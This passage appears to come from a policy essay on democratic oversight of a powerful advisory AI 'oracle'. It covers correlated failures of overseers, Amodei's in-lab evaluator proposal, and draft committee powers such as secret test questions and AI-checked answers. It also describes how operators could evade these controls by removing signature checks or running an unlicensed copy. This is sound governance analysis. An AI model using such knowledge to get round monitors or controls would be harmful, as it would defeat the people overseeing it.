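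Rost's most useful point for a national committee is that safeguards can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint them. These checks are separate because legislators can judge the economy for themselves. If nobody can independently judge an AI system's performance, explanations, questioning and sanctions all weaken at once.

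Adding overseers helps much less when they can all be misled by the same source. Suppose a committee, a court and an inspector each miss 20% of abuses. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of abuses (0.2³). Now suppose they all rely on the same explanation of the oracle's answers, which misleads all of them in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent in the rest. They will all miss about 10.7% of abuses (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), more than 13 times as many. A fourth overseer who relied on the same explanation would barely reduce that figure.

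Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to inspect a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they couldn't follow it even with full access. Research may solve opacity. Better institutions can also help limit a system's scope and avoid dependence on a single system. But Rost thinks incomprehensible reasoning and a permanent gap in ability would require new political theory.

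One objection is that such a system was bound to fail a test built from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. This reply is fairly weak, because the paper examines each institution on only one of the six criteria. But the argument about shared failure doesn't depend on the test, and the history of intelligence oversight supports that argument.

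An oracle only advises, which should make oversight easier. Rost's closest example is COMPAS, a computer program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider its scores if they were warned about its limits and the score did not determine the sentence. This arrangement works only if judges can form their own opinions. A minister who can't follow an oracle's argument may have no good reason to reject its advice and may not dare to, which would make the advice close to an order.

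People write the questions, which would give overseers an advantage that Rost's case lacks. A judge doesn't need to understand advanced economics to see that a minister has asked how to win the next election. National oversight should therefore concentrate on questions, though officials could still split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. For answers, Rost suggests limiting such systems to fields where people can judge the results. Like Bostrom, Rost also suggests having differently built systems check each other, though they could share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

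### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside laboratories

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would give outsiders their own source of facts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed organisations would test the most advanced models, and that the government could block a dangerous one, even from internal use. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, which it did not do in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety work.

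Evaluators with that access might have noticed several of the failures in the table much sooner, because they would not have had to wait for an agency to report itself. Amodei writes that such evaluators have already begun work at Anthropic. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them, so a law would make them more independent.

The plan's main weakness for a national oracle is that it assumes the government is an independent regulator. If the government owned the system, the people who wanted the answers would also hold the power to block. Tests of the model's capabilities also wouldn't reveal what ministers had asked it. Evaluators would need access to the questions, and they should report to the legislature and the courts rather than to the ministry that runs the system.

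Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model. An oracle law could require a similar delay before the oracle answers any question about building a stronger AI, so that judges and evaluators have time to object.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to an earlier essay by Amodei by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but his company would still know more than the legislators writing the rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, wants AI expertise that AI companies don't own. He also expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that the new Democratic Congress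 passes.

### What national oversight can't do for foreigners

National overseers answer to their own citizens. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and most of the debate about it concerns Americans whose messages the agencies also collect. An oracle committee might stop a president from asking how to defeat a domestic opponent but approve a question about how to impose the worst possible trade deal on a neighbouring country, because the members' own voters would benefit.

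Courts have given foreigners some protection. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the BND must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad, which is why Germany created its panel of judges. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights allowed two people living outside Britain to challenge British interception of their messages. The United States has a special court for complaints from Europeans, but the court neither confirms nor denies to them that surveillance took place. The court also depends on an executive order, which a president can revoke.

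These rights mainly protect individuals' privacy. They wouldn't give a foreign government a share of the benefits or a way to challenge a question put to the system about its negotiating position. A national law could create an advocate for foreigners and let allied observers inspect the records, but the same legislature could remove both. Foreign governments would have to rely on treaties, or on having something the state needed.

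### Draft powers for a national committee

A legislature could give its committee the following powers:

1. *Approval.* The machine accepts a question only with a judge's digital signature. In an emergency, officials may ask first, but a judge must review the question within 24 hours.
2. *Membership.* The committee has nine legislators, with no majority for the governing party. The executive can't choose or dismiss them, and members stay until their successors take over, so that vacancies can't destroy the quorum.
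3. *Direct access.* The committee employs its own engineers at the site and receives every question, answer and log entry as the machine creates it. It keeps these on its own computers, in its own building.
4. *Testing.* The committee secretly submits forbidden questions to see whether the reviewers catch them, and has a separate AI examine a sample of answers.
5. *Secret answers.* A board that includes health, consumer and foreign affairs officials decides whether to withhold an answer. The answer becomes public after a year unless the board votes again, except for methods of mass killing.
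6. *Suspension.* Five members can stop the machine for 14 days. A court can extend this.
7. *Publication.* If the government objects to a report, a court decides within 30 days what the committee may publish.
8. *Expiry.* The judges' signing keys stop working every two years unless the legislature renews them.

Not many tests are needed. If reviewers miss 10% of forbidden questions, 30 test questions have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). The testers would have to remove these questions before they reached the oracle, and vary the questions' style so that reviewers didn't learn to recognise them.

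Direct access is the most important power, because the other powers depend on accurate information. It is also the riskiest, because the committee's computers would hold the same secrets as the operator's. Twenty engineers and nine legislators would be a large group to trust with a method for making a virus. For such answers, the law could allow only two engineers to inspect the full text and let the legislators see only the question and the decision.

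The government would still control the building. It could force its engineers to remove the signature check or run a second copy elsewhere, as the host of a shared body might. Independent inspectors could look for unexplained chips and electricity use, and the law could protect staff who reported an unlicensed copy. If the government also ignored the courts, the committee could do little except tell the public.
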